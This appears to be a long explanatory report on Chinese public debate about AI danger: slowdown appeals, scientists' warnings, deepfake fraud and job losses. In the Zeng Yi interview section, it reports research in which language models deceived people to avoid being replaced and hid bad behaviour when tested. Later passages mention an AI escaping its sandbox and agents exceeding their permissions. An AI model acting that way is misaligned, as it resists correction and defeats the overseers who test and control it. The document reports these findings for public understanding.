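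The two Guancha articles make the best comparison because the same site covered two appeals to slow down within four days. It gave a sympathetic explanation of Pachocki's appeal, which did not include chip limits. Amodei's did, and the headline on that article complained that Americans always have to drag China into it. The article still lists Amodei's three steps and ends with fresh warnings about AI running out of control, so Guancha had not changed its view of the danger. The article also repeats a rebuke from Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson. On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, she had objected to attacks on China, so she cannot have been answering the essay.

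Xi's meeting with Trump later that month offers some support for the first explanation too. According to Thorbecke, they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, so China accepted a remedy that applied to both countries. But reporting an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress.

There is also evidence for the second explanation. Much of the Global Times investigation would stand even if Amodei had never mentioned China, because its argument about market power applies to any slowdown that the leading companies design. The Qiushi columnist had no chip limits to object to, yet proposed guardrails and record-keeping and did not suggest slowing down. The November article in Qiushi described a threat to human survival but did not suggest slowing down either. State media accept that the danger is real, but none of these texts shows that they would accept a fair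 slowdown. President Trump would not accept one either. He dismissed the calls for a slowdown on 14 September because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins".

Anthropic already had a reputation in China when it called for a slowdown, and this probably also affected how people there received the call. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that the company was urging tighter export controls and accusing Chinese rivals of unauthorised distillation. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a popular post of 13 September by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match him in his speciality within a year. He calls the race cruel and says he has no choice but to join it. He worries about where AI is taking society, but he still does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced systems with everyone.

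Officials and state outlets were also harsher than many Chinese specialists. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) finds that people in China's technology and policy circles responded to the idea of a slowdown much as Americans did, with scepticism rather than rejection. Reactions to a plan that slowed both countries equally, with no chip limits and no association with Anthropic, would distinguish between the explanations better than anything in September did. Pachocki's appeal came closest to such a plan, but the outlet that covered it favourably does not speak for the state.

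## Scientists and public intellectuals who warn about AI in popular media

Eight months before Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow down, the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi made a similar suggestion in People's Daily. He said it would be better to slow the pace slightly and lay a solid foundation for safety than to rush and lead society into ruin. His suggestion did not include limits on chips, and no American company was behind it. It was an invited expert's opinion and does not commit the Party to slowing AI development, but it shows that the editors were willing to print the idea, at least in general terms and from a Chinese scientist.

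### Zeng Yi's interview in People's Daily

Zeng is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and runs an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. On 9 January 2026, People's Daily printed his conversation with Peng Fei, one of its staff commentators, on page 7. The conversation was prompted by a statement on superintelligence that many prominent people around the world had signed since October 2025. Peng said it called for developers to "put off" (暂缓) superintelligence. The original statement, from the Future of Life Institute, was stronger and called for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and until the public supported them.

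Peng first asked how AGI differs from superintelligence. Zeng described AGI as a tool that processes information about as well as a person. Superintelligence, he said, would be close to a living being, with its own consciousness and with thoughts that people would struggle to understand or control. It might be "super-altruistic" or "super-evil". He cited research in which some current language models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and some hid their bad behaviour when they recognised a test.

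These examples are the most concrete part of the interview, but Zeng does not name a study or a model. Researchers usually get such results by putting a model in an invented situation. The results show what the model can do under pressure, not how often it behaves that way, and a newspaper reader could not have known this.

Peng then objected that people have always learned to manage new technologies in the end. Zeng replied that AI, unlike earlier tools, might think for itself and surpass human intelligence. He said the core risks were loss of control and failed alignment, which means that an AI's goals do not match human values. A small mismatch could lead to catastrophe because a very capable system would pursue the wrong goal effectively. AI also learns from the internet, which contains many examples of people's worst behaviour.

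Zeng's argument about mismatched goals doesn't depend on AI being conscious. But he describes superintelligence as almost alive, which makes his warning easier for authors like Yang Jianlei to dismiss.

Zeng thinks developers can handle near-term problems, such as leaked data and disinformation, by attacking their own models, fixing the weaknesses they find and testing again. He expects the current method of teaching AI human values, through human feedback, to fail with superintelligence. He wants safety built into a model's "genes" so that nobody can delete it, and hopes that AI will develop empathy and a moral sense of its own. He doesn't explain how developers could achieve this. His hope also fits poorly with Xi's later demand for human control, since a machine with its own moral judgement might refuse orders, including one to shut down.

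The interview ends with international politics. Peng complained that some developed countries were pushing ahead with AI at full speed. Zeng asked for an international body that could enforce decisions, said developed countries with advanced technology had a special duty to prevent reckless development, and recommended China's Global AI Governance Initiative. He suggested slowing down only after making these points, so a reader could easily think he meant that the United States should slow down.

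China Daily published the English excerpts, *Superintelligence development* (2026), on 13 February. The editors cut the two examples of deceptive models, Peng's questions and the sentence about core risks. They also left out the word "developed", so the duty to prevent reckless development applied to every country with advanced AI, including China. The English headline included the phrase "Better slow than sorry", while the Chinese headline was only a question about why the world was paying attention. English readers therefore saw a clearer call to slow down, with less of the evidence for it.

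### The extinction remark in July

Zeng was blunter on 4 July at the World Peace Forum, an annual conference on international security in Beijing. Guancha quotes him as saying that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction (灭绝) "has always existed", because people have not yet found a way to stop AI exploiting their weaknesses. In January he had used the vaguer phrase 万劫不复, which means ruin without hope of recovery and can apply to an individual as well as a species.

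The January interview still makes the better case. Guancha's short report does not mention mismatched goals or deceptive models. It quotes Zeng as saying that AI can never be completely safe and that people should therefore never let it make decisions for them. That conclusion needs more support, because no medicine is completely safe either, and people still take medicine after weighing the risks. Zeng then turns to a different danger, people handing their responsibilities to AI agents, which is close to what Wen Ping feared in Qiushi later that month.

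Guancha's post went up on Sina, a large news portal, at 15:24 with Zeng's name in the headline. Thirty-three minutes later, another Sina account reposted it with only his quotation about the end of humanity as the headline, so people scrolling past would not have seen who said it.

Zeng had already told the United Nations Security Council almost the same thing in July 2023, including the point about human weaknesses. So the headline is poor evidence that he had become more worried by 2026, or that officials had only recently allowed him to say this.

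### How the setting changes the message

Zeng spoke to the press at least twice more in 2026, and his emphasis changed each time.

| Outlet and date | Setting | The danger | What Zeng wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Daily, 9 January | Interview with a commentator | Superintelligence with the wrong goals | Built-in safety, a global body, a slightly slower pace |
| Guancha, 4 July | Security conference | Human extinction; people giving up responsibility | People making their own decisions |
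| China News Service, 26 July | Science association forum | Bad human behaviour that models have learned | A moral sense in AI, plus outside rules |
| Guangming Online, 5 November | Internet summit | Hidden hazards and repeated accidents | Public safety services and shared warnings |

The science forum took place on 25 July, days after news of the Hugging Face break-in. According to China News Service, Zeng's team had listed 176 kinds of negative human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models. Zeng concluded that most of the risks had not yet appeared. That is possible, but models may never have learned to behave in the other ways, or the tests may have missed those behaviours. The news report doesn't describe the tests, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

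In November, Zeng argued in an interview with Guangming Online at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that people can have both safety and development with AI. He was reversing a saying by the philosopher Mencius, that a person who cannot have both fish and bear's paw must choose between them. Zeng said research had shown that a model can be highly safe with no real loss of ability, and that safety rules are not meant to limit development.

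This can be reconciled with Zeng's January call for a slower pace, because in January he was talking about superintelligence, and in November about models that developers can already test. A safe model may also be as capable as an unsafe one but take longer to build. Guangming Online's article did not explain this to readers. It tied the words of Zeng, who chairs the conference's own AI committee, to the summit's theme. The setting still allowed for a practical idea, that countries should tell each other about AI accidents so that the same ones do not keep happening.

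### Other scientists and public figures

Several better-known figures share Zeng's concern. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks AI poses a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, The Economist reported in August 2024. The article named two others who thought AI might threaten the human race: Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, and Xue Lan, who chairs the expert committee behind China's 2021 ethical norms for AI. It included little of their reasoning.

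Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, talks more about diplomacy. In Paris in February 2025, according to the BBC, she said that hostility between China and the United States was damaging cooperation on AI risks. She also argued that open-source AI makes problems easier to find and fix. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer on the same panel, replied that criminals can use open models too.

Fang Binxing, an engineer known as the father of China's internet firewall, gave a more technical account in a textbook on AI safety that he edited in 2020. He argued that an AI system might escape control if it can cause damage, makes decisions that nobody can explain and can evolve on its own.

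Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also discusses Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China. In 2022 he told an audience in Wuzhen that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines were about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain, not that they rebel. Zhang is also chief scientist at a company that sells AI security products, so he gains when people take such problems seriously.

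Official slogans can leave scholars room to express their own doubts. In August 2026 Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, answered the first of Xi's four questions, on how to get along with thinking machines, in the Jiangsu Party magazine Qunzhong. He wrote that AI already reasons better than any human brain, and asked whether people could avoid giving up their place as rulers of the world. He thinks people still have intuition, moral feeling and taste that AI does not, but he declined to say whether AI would always lack these. He also expects relations with AI to stay dangerous as long as people deceive, rob and fight one another, because AI learns from them. The Yangtse Evening Post, a local newspaper, posted the essay on its website.

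Some popular accounts rely almost entirely on foreign ideas. Yu Huaxin's column of 9 August on Sina Finance explains existential risk in plain language. It includes longtermism, the view that preventing extinction is especially important because a huge number of people may live in the future. Yu draws on "the latest research" from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed in April 2024, so the column gives readers an outdated picture of who is working on the subject.

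### Company leaders

Eric Xu of Huawei said at a press conference in Shanghai on 17 September that Chinese companies "may need to speed up" to "feel the risks". Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier* (2026) gives more of his reasoning. He said that American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may therefore see dangers that Chinese developers cannot. He added that development and risk need to be balanced.

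Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, notes that the New York Post reported Xu as saying Chinese researchers must go faster. Xu's tentative remark became an instruction as it passed from one English-language outlet to another. Stan also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who told The Wall Street Journal that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their work is more advanced.

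Xu has a point, since researchers learn things from a powerful model that they cannot learn from a weak one. But Chinese companies can also learn from accidents that have already happened, such as the Hugging Face break-in or Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox, without building a stronger model. Huawei would also profit from a faster race, because it is China's main domestic supplier of computing equipment for advanced AI. Xu said the same day that the company could not make enough to meet demand.

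Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is a co-author of a recent company paper that, according to Thorbecke, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". A technical paper is better evidence of what DeepSeek's engineers worry about than a conference slogan, but it is weaker evidence of Liang's own views, because a chief executive may approve a paper without writing that sentence. An engineer may also call an agent untrustworthy because it makes mistakes or exceeds its permissions, without expecting it to threaten humanity.

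### Experts who doubt the extinction argument

Some Chinese authors reject extinction warnings but still take loss of control seriously. Fang Shimin, a well-known science writer, argued in his newsletter on 2 October that anyone who expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity has seen too much science fiction. He thinks present AI is not truly intelligent, yet he also thinks a disaster from runaway AI is increasingly likely, because companies want models that rewrite and improve themselves without human help. These positions are hard to reconcile. Even if present AI isn't intelligent, Fang needs to explain why a system that can keep making itself cleverer would stop short of superintelligence.

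Chen Xiaoping, who directs a robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, raised other concerns at the July science forum. He spoke about risks to production, public safety and people's livelihoods, and about the public's poor understanding of AI. He said AI ethics should help AI do good as well as prevent harm. This fits the official emphasis on development, but it is also a reasonable priority for a roboticist.

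Zheng Youde wrote in the business newspaper Yicai on 20 September about the accusation that safety talk serves American companies. Zheng found it very odd that the companies giving the warnings were still racing to build stronger models. In Zheng's view, this did not prove that they were spreading panic on purpose, but they might be using safety to strengthen their position. Zheng also separated three things that people often mix up. An agent's escape from a test is a fact, the chance of a worse escape in ordinary use is a judgement, and a pause is a policy choice. A person can therefore accept the fact without supporting a pause. Zheng also criticised Americans who dismiss every warning as hype.

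Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, reports that some scholars see talk of superintelligence as a new sales pitch or a form of entertainment. He agrees that the industry's stories can do harm but thinks it would be a mistake to consider only that harm, because superintelligence raises real questions about existence.

### Is defining AI risk a form of rivalry?

Dong Ting (2025) develops this suspicion most fully in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay that China Daily published and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy then put on its website. Dong begins by describing how officials from rival countries nod when Geoffrey Hinton says AI may threaten human survival, sign declarations, and then go back to competing. Dong asks why even a threat to survival cannot unite them.

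Dong's answer is that countries now compete to define the risk itself. Normally people identify a danger and then design rules for it. Nuclear weapons have measurable effects, such as blast and radiation, but nobody can prove to everyone which AI risk is greatest. Each side therefore promotes the definition that suits it:

- The United States stresses existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes American companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.
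- Europe stresses ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can build on its experience in regulating data.
- China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western leadership.

Companies and academic professions do the same, according to Dong. Anthropic, for example, promotes safety methods in which it claims special expertise.

Unlike Global Times, Dong applies the suspicion to China as well. Dong also writes that technical safeguards remain necessary however people define the risk. Still, a warning can be true even if someone benefits from it. People also need evidence about AI itself, and more of it was available by the end of 2026 than when Dong was writing.

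Dong proposes letting countries try different kinds of governance and learn from one another, instead of seeking one global agreement. That could work well for biased algorithms or chatbots in schools, where a country can correct its mistakes. But an AI system that escapes control could spread across borders, so one country's failed experiment could harm everyone. If Hinton is right about the danger, Dong's proposal is too weak.

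### Belief, permission or international standing

When a Chinese expert warns about AI in public, the warning may reflect sincere belief, official permission, a wish for standing abroad, or several of these at once. Logogram notes that experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat messages that officials have given them. But where leaders have not settled on a view, experts have considerable freedom, so what they say is some evidence of what they think. Logogram suspects that some want to join a global class of farsighted scientists, especially those who took up the subject recently and have little of substance to say.

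Publication is good evidence that the authorities permit a warning, but it does little to show that the scientist believes it. A long record of such warnings is better evidence of belief, particularly if it began before the subject was fashionable. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that might surpass people, and he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Zeng's remark about extinction also dates back at least three years.

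Spending is another way to judge whether these figures believe their own warnings. Huang has called for investing as much in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, but Logogram finds that his academy has not produced much safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his laboratory has one of the largest groups in China working on safety. This gives more reason to think Zhou believes what he says, although his state-backed laboratory may also be following official priorities.

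Logogram finds little sign that Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo say more about AI risk abroad than at home, as experts would if they mainly wanted to impress foreigners. Most of the statements it collected from them are in Chinese, often from events with no foreign audience. Zeng has mentioned extinction in both New York and Beijing, although the Beijing event, the World Peace Forum, also has foreign guests.

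Changes in the official line would give better evidence of whether experts are following instructions or saying what they believe. If several experts adopted the same new phrase in the same week, the most likely explanation would be that they had been told to use it. An expert who kept warning about extinction after state media had dropped the subject would most likely be speaking from belief. Since the Qiushi article of November 2026, a scientist's first mention of human survival has been less useful as evidence, because the scientist may have long held that view or may be speaking only because the subject has become safer.

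## Media alarm over face-swap fraud, deepfakes and lost jobs

Chinese editors who hesitate to print a scientist's warning about extinction readily print stories about face-swap fraud. These stories have a victim, a sum of money and often an arrest, and no expert disputes that such scams happen. The police supply many of them to make viewers more wary of fraud. The stories also show the state protecting the public. A report on losing control of AI has no arrest to announce and no advice that viewers could follow at home.

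Readers already understand the danger of losing their jobs to AI. But companies that replace workers with AI are often doing what the government asks of them under its "AI+" programme, so an outlet can't say much about the harm without raising questions about the policy.

### The Baotou video call

The best-known Chinese story about AI fraud began in Fuzhou on 20 April 2023, when a man surnamed Guo, the legal representative of a technology company, took a WeChat video call from someone he believed to be a friend. According to TechNode's *Face swapping fraud sparks AI powered crime fears in China* (2023), the caller had stolen the friend's account and used AI to imitate the friend's face.

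The supposed friend said he was bidding for a contract in another city and needed a deposit of 4.3 million yuan (about $612,000), which had to pass through a company account. He sent a screenshot that seemed to show the money on its way to Guo. Without waiting for it to arrive, Guo sent that amount of his company's money within ten minutes. He discovered the fraud when he contacted his real friend. The receiving account was at a bank in Baotou, Inner Mongolia. China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'* (2023) reports that Baotou police and the bank stopped 3.37 million yuan, but 931,600 yuan had already gone.

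The fake face helped deceive Guo, but he also trusted a stolen account, a plausible errand and a forged screenshot. He could have avoided the whole loss by waiting for his bank to confirm the payment, even without noticing anything odd about the video.

Baotou's police published the case on their WeChat account. On 22 May the hashtag "AI fraud is breaking out" (#AI诈骗正在爆发#) reached Weibo's trending list, according to 21英语网's *AI换脸”又上热搜,有人10分钟被骗走430万!警方提醒* (2023), and one case was now being treated as a national wave. Some details also changed in news reports. Global Times' *Chinese netizens stay alert over AI scam* (2023) put the call on "Friday afternoon", which made a month-old crime look three days old. Reuters' *‘Deepfake’ scam in China fans worries over AI-driven fraud* called it a fraud in northern China, although Guo's company was in Fuzhou.

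On 9 June Xinhua reported that there was no wave of such fraud and that police had found fewer than ten cases in the whole country. In a longer version of the report, an officer on the police ministry's expert panel said the coverage had described typical details of some cases inaccurately. The officer did not say which cases, and Xinhua itself retold Guo's story much as the Baotou police had. The correction is therefore about how common the fraud was, and gives no reason to doubt that Guo lost the money. The officer said the fraud was rare because a criminal needed many photographs and voice recordings of one person, control of that person's WeChat account, and a good knowledge of the target's relationships.

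The alarm continued after the correction. Ten days later, the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly still opened an article with "AI fraud erupts!" and the 4.3 million yuan. In a Zhejiang newspaper in April 2025, an anti-fraud officer in Guizhou, which was not involved in the case, described what is clearly the same fraud as a typical example. The story appeared again in June 2026 in OECD's *AI Voice Cloning and Scam Ads Lead to Financial Harm in China* (2026), an AI-written summary of news reports. A reader who saw all of these could easily think there were several victims.

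### Newer cases and what the figures count

By 2026 face-swap fraud had become less rare. In September the police ministry reported that forces had solved more than 300 cases worth over 500 million yuan, the largest worth 20 million. Many readers saw these figures third-hand, in articles such as Baobian's *杀猪盘用上了AI，骗局开始批量生产* (2026), which a business account published on WeChat and Huxiu reposted. Baobian took the figures from another newspaper. A lawyer, Meng Bo (2026), treats them as a running total rather than one year's cases. The average is nearly 1.7 million yuan per case, far more than most losses reported in the press, so a few very large cases probably account for much of the money.

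Even so, face swaps are a tiny part of fraud in China. AIX Caijing's *我被AI诈骗盯上了* (2026) reports that police solved 258,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2025. Even if all 300 face-swap cases had happened that year, they would be about one in 860. Fraud as a whole was also falling. In June, 第一财经's *公安部：我国电诈案件发案已连续8个月同比下降* (2026) reported that cases had been down year on year for eight months in a row.

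The police figure certainly understates total AI fraud, because it covers only solved face-swap cases. Liu Zongxin, a lawyer, told Baobian that many victims are too ashamed to report the crime. AI can also carry out most of a scam without faking a face. Baobian cites an Anthropic report on a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users they were talking to real people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personalities that ran on Claude chatted with at least 25,000 users, who had to buy credits to continue. The studio hired people to appear on the video calls.

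State television prefers cases with a strong personal story. CCTV热线12's *AI换脸诈骗男网友13万元* (2026) describes a man in Shandong who had an online girlfriend for six years. She was actually married with a child and short of money. She animated the face on a forged identity card for their video chats, then faked a conversation with a "brother" about compensation for a family factory. He sent her more than 130,000 yuan in half a year and discovered the fraud only when a debt collector called him.

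Other cases involve no personal relationship. The OECD's monitor has short, AI-written summaries of two, *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) and *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026).

| Case | What AI imitated | Who or what it fooled | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, 2025 | Attractive women | 15 people | Over 1.71 million yuan lost | Baobian |
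| Supreme People's Court example, February 2026 | A grandson's voice | Three elderly people | 60,000 yuan lost | Baobian |
| Nanjing, 2025 | Account holders' faces | A financial platform | 15,996 yuan stolen | OECD |
| Changsha, 2026 | Account holders' faces | Payment platforms | Over 50,000 yuan stolen | OECD |
| Jiaozhou, 2026 | Strangers' faces | Social media and video platforms | Over 600,000 yuan earned | Xinhua |

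In the last three cases, people used AI to fool a machine. Xinhua explained in June how the Jiaozhou gang did this. The gang bought names, identity numbers and photographs for 5 to 10 yuan a set and used foreign AI tools to turn the photographs into clips of people blinking and shaking their heads. When a platform required a face check, a "virtual camera" program played the clip in place of live video from the phone's camera. The gang sold more than 80,000 verified accounts, many for 30 to 50 yuan each, to buyers who advertised gambling and pornography. The people in the photographs could have done nothing to prevent this, however careful they were on video calls.

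Xinhua's reporters put most of the blame on the criminals. They describe the suspects as mostly about 20 years old, jobless and addicted to the internet, and say the data came from hackers abroad and from "moles" inside organisations. They say little about the platforms that let 80,000 false accounts through, and call them only "mainstream", though several experts ask platforms to improve their checks. Criticism of the state is easier to find in a journal. Gao and colleagues (2025), who work for the Beijing police, write in *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究* that China's laws and technical defences against AI crime still have gaps.

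Courts also focus on the people involved. China has no separate offence of AI fraud, and judges do not lengthen a sentence merely because the fraudster used AI. According to Baobian, someone who knowingly supplies tools to a particular fraud gang can face life in prison as an accomplice, while a supplier who knew only vaguely that a customer was breaking the law may face at most three years.

Police treat AI-made rumours as a third kind of crime, alongside fraud and theft. 央视新闻's *公安部：上半年共侦办利用AI工具生成网络谣言案件170余起* (2026) covers a July briefing at which a Ministry of Public Security official said police had handled more than 170 rumour cases and punished more than 190 people in six months. The official gave no such count for fraud. China Daily describes examples from Shanxi, including a faked fire at a concert venue and an invented accident at a company, for which police punished an employee.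 These fakes could well cause panic, but the state also pursues them partly because it is quite often the injured party. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put political deepfakes first in his list of AI's risks.

### What police tell viewers to do

The standard advice is to test whether a video caller is real. In April 2025 Wu Kegang, a senior anti-fraud officer in Ningxia, told readers of a local evening paper to ask the caller to blink three times, touch their nose or wave a hand in front of their face, and to watch for delays and distortions. He also advised asking something that only the real person would know.

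This works best against a prerecorded clip, which cannot respond. It may also disrupt a live face-swap program. But a fraudster can avoid the test by keeping the call short. In a Jinan case that a Hunan news site described in 2023, the call lasted seven seconds before the "relative" blamed a bad signal and switched to typing. Live face swaps are also improving, so looking for glitches will not work for long.

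Other advice applies however convincing the fake is. China's financial regulator, 国家金融监督管理总局 (2023), told people to confirm a caller's identity through another channel, in person or with the caller's friends and family. An anti-fraud guide printed with Xinhua's 2023 report recommended delaying transfers by 2 or 24 hours, which leaves time to stop the payment. Either step would probably have kept Guo from losing money.

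Some of the warnings conflict. In a cartoon for September's Cybersecurity Publicity Week, *【2026网安周】AI陷阱大揭秘丨骗取人脸信息的诈骗套路要认清*, 刘 (2026) tells people to be highly suspicious of anyone who asks them to perform set movements or read out numbers, because criminals collect such recordings. Someone who followed this advice might refuse when a careful friend tried the test recommended by the police. Science and Technology Daily reported from the July briefing that people can also upload a suspicious video, voice recording or picture to the national anti-fraud app, which looks for signs of AI. This helps with a saved clip, but much less during a live call from a crying relative.

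Nearly all of this is left to users, and self-media can end up blaming them. In an October article on China.com, Fayuan Guancha calls people's everyday photographs a free meal for fraudsters and tells readers that by sharing their lives they are helping scammers meet their targets. In one of its examples, a fraudster used an Australia-based lawyer's fitness and holiday pictures to deceive someone else. The lawyer had shared pictures as hundreds of millions of people do every day, but the article says much less about how the fraudster got an investment app and a working face-swap tool.

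### Faked actors and doctors

Advertisers also fake faces, often those of celebrities, who can complain in public. Xinmin Weekly (2023) described shopping livestreams in which the actresses Dilraba Dilmurat and Yang Mi seemed to be selling goods. In November 2025 the actress Wen Zhengrong found several livestreams using her likeness at the same time. She asked in the comments of one, if the presenter was Wen Zhengrong, who she was, and the account blocked her.

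Fake doctors can do more harm, because a viewer may buy a useless product instead of getting treatment. The best-known case involves Zhang Wenhong, an infectious-disease specialist in Shanghai whom many Chinese people came to trust during the Covid-19 pandemic. In December 2024, a video with his face and a synthetic voice advertised protein bars. Zhang told reporters that he had complained to the platform repeatedly, but the sellers kept returning with new accounts. Older people were a likely audience for such videos because they knew his face well and had less experience with synthetic video.

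Coverage of these cases blames sellers first and platforms second, but it is more critical of platforms than fraud reporting usually is. Complaints like Zhang's raise the question of why the company could not stop the same video from coming back. The law gives victims limited help. An expert told Xinmin Weekly that enforcing their rights is costly for ordinary people, who may receive little even if they win, and called for stricter control of the technology at its source. China has since required labels on synthetic content, but a seller who wants viewers to believe in a fake doctor has a strong incentive to leave the label off.

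A harder case by late 2026 was "face-blending" (融脸), which produces a face that strongly resembles a real person's without copying it exactly. 第一帮帮团's *视频通话里的熟人可能是AI生成！警惕AI换脸诈骗！民警提醒* (2026) reports that a blended version of the actor Peng Yuchang had reached Weibo's trending list. Viewers also said that characters in an AI video based on *Dream of the Red Chamber* looked like 17 actors from the 1987 television series, and one of them, Zhang Li, said she had never given permission. The post then moves straight on to fraudsters who imitate relatives on video calls. The two problems have little in common. Zhang Li has a dispute with a producer about rights and money, which checks for fake callers, such as asking them to touch their nose, will not settle.

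### Delivery riders and the algorithm

Reporting on work has been most effective when it has blamed platform companies. On 8 September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* (People) published the investigation "Delivery riders, trapped in the system". According to Sixth Tone, the reporter set out to learn why so many riders had accidents and only later turned to the algorithms.

According to the magazine, the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018, partly because riders who feared fines ran red lights and rode against traffic to arrive on time. The system recorded the shorter trips and the deadlines tightened, so each rider who broke the law made it harder for the others to obey it. This could happen without any engineer intending that riders break the law.

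One of the two big companies, Ele.me, responded within a day by adding a button that let customers agree to wait five or ten minutes longer. Many people objected that the company was asking its customers to solve a problem it had created. Its rival Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway. In July 2021 seven government bodies told platforms to set more moderate deadlines and stop using the "strictest algorithm" to judge riders. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also require platforms that manage workers by algorithm to protect those workers' pay and rest.

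Most journalism achieves less than this. But Sixth Tone notes that outsiders still find it hard to check whether companies' improvements work. The story also makes the state look good, perhaps better than it deserves. The magazine cited Shanghai traffic police figures showing that in the first half of 2017 a delivery rider was killed or injured in the city every two and a half days on average. Officials had therefore known about the danger for about four years before they told platforms to change.

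Other investigations covered surveillance in factories and offices, including one titled "My Boss Isn't Human", and matchmaking apps that trained people to click on the "right" profiles. Media pressure also helped to curb face scans at hotel check-ins. Sixth Tone finds that Chinese reporters pay more attention to everyday life than American reporters, who look more for discrimination. It also finds that Chinese reporters seldom follow a regulatory question closely until officials have decided it, when it is too late to influence the decision.

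### Driverless taxis in Wuhan

The riders' jobs had become worse, but a dispute in Wuhan in July 2024 raised the possibility of workers losing their jobs altogether. Baidu was running several hundred driverless taxis there under the name Apollo Go (萝卜快跑). With subsidies, a ride could cost as little as 4 yuan, while an ordinary taxi charged 18 or more for a similar distance. A local taxi company petitioned the transport authorities to limit the driverless cars, saying they were taking the livelihoods of people at the bottom of society. Then one of the cars hit a pedestrian, who Baidu said had crossed against a red light, and the subject was soon trending on Weibo.

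The taxi company's evidence was thin. It said that four of its 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because of low income, but taxis had been losing passengers to ride-hailing apps for years. Still, drivers were worried, with good reason, about what would happen when there were thousands of robotaxis. Baidu planned to have 1,000 in the city by the end of the year, and China had about seven million registered ride-hailing drivers. Many of them had started driving after losing other work, so the usual advice to find a new occupation meant changing jobs again.

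People argued mainly about whether Baidu's prices were fair, whether its slow cars blocked traffic, and whether it owed the drivers anything. But Baidu needed permits from Wuhan's officials, who had opened thousands of kilometres of road to driverless vehicles because they wanted the industry in their city. Blaming the company was accurate but incomplete, and it let the public argue loudly about automation without having to say much about the city's decision to invite it.

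### Workers dismissed because of AI

Two more recent cases gave workers legal backing. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a man who had collected map data by hand since 2009. His company switched to automated collection, closed his department and dismissed him. In late April 2026, just before Labour Day, a Hangzhou court published a similar case. A supervisor surnamed Zhou had checked the quality of AI models' answers for 25,000 yuan a month. The company said AI could now do the work and offered Zhou another post at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused and lost the job.

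Both employers relied on a clause in the Labour Contract Law. It lets a company dismiss someone if the "objective circumstances" behind the contract have changed so much that neither side can carry it out, and they cannot agree on new terms. An arbitration panel in Beijing and the judges in Hangzhou rejected this argument for much the same reason. Adopting AI, unlike a forced relocation, is the company's own choice, so the company cannot make the worker bear all the consequences. The Hangzhou judges also thought a 40 percent pay cut was not a reasonable offer.

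The rulings are much weaker than a ban on replacing people with AI, which is how news reports, especially abroad, made them sound. Unlawful dismissal usually costs an employer twice the normal severance pay, which a company can afford if AI saves it enough. The same law also lists "major technological innovation" among the grounds for mass layoffs, provided the employer first tries to change the workers' contracts, consults them and reports to the labour authorities. A company can also let contracts expire or hire fewer graduates. The rulings don't protect taxi drivers and delivery riders who have no employment contract.

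The cases are still very good publicity for the state. They put the blame on an employer who cuts corners and show a public institution putting things right, without raising the question of whether companies should adopt AI quickly.

### How state media answer the fear of replacement

A court case can reassure someone who has a job, but for everyone else, state media in 2026 relied mostly on the argument that AI will create jobs as well as destroy them. Yang Jianlei makes the theoretical case in an essay in Hongqi Wengao, arguing that machines free people from dull and dangerous tasks. The popular version uses figures from the labour ministry, which has recognised 72 new occupations in about five years, more than 20 of them connected with AI, and estimates that each new occupation can support 300,000 to 500,000 jobs in its early years.

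If that holds for the 20 AI occupations, they would provide 6 to 10 million jobs. The ministry gives no estimate of jobs lost, so this figure doesn't show the net change in employment. A new occupation also doesn't always mean additional work. If someone loses a customer service job and retrains as an AI trainer, the figure includes the new job but doesn't subtract the old one.

The official employment figures do not separate the effect of AI from other causes either. Urban unemployment averaged 5.2 percent in 2025, but among people aged 16 to 24 who were not students, it reached 18.9 percent that August. A record 12.7 million students were due to graduate in 2026. AI may be making it harder for young people to find a first job, since it does best at the routine tasks that companies give to beginners. But a weak property market and cautious employers would produce the same numbers.

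The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 calls for assessing the risk to employment and steering innovation towards uses that create jobs, and in January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy document on AI and employment. Sheehan describes officials who fear public anxiety as well as unemployment itself, which helps to explain why the media then acknowledged that some jobs would go but turned quickly to training courses and new professions. This coverage leaves workers to do most of the adjusting, and the fraud warnings similarly leave most of the checking to the person who answers the phone.

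## Liu Cixin and Chinese science fiction in talk about AI danger

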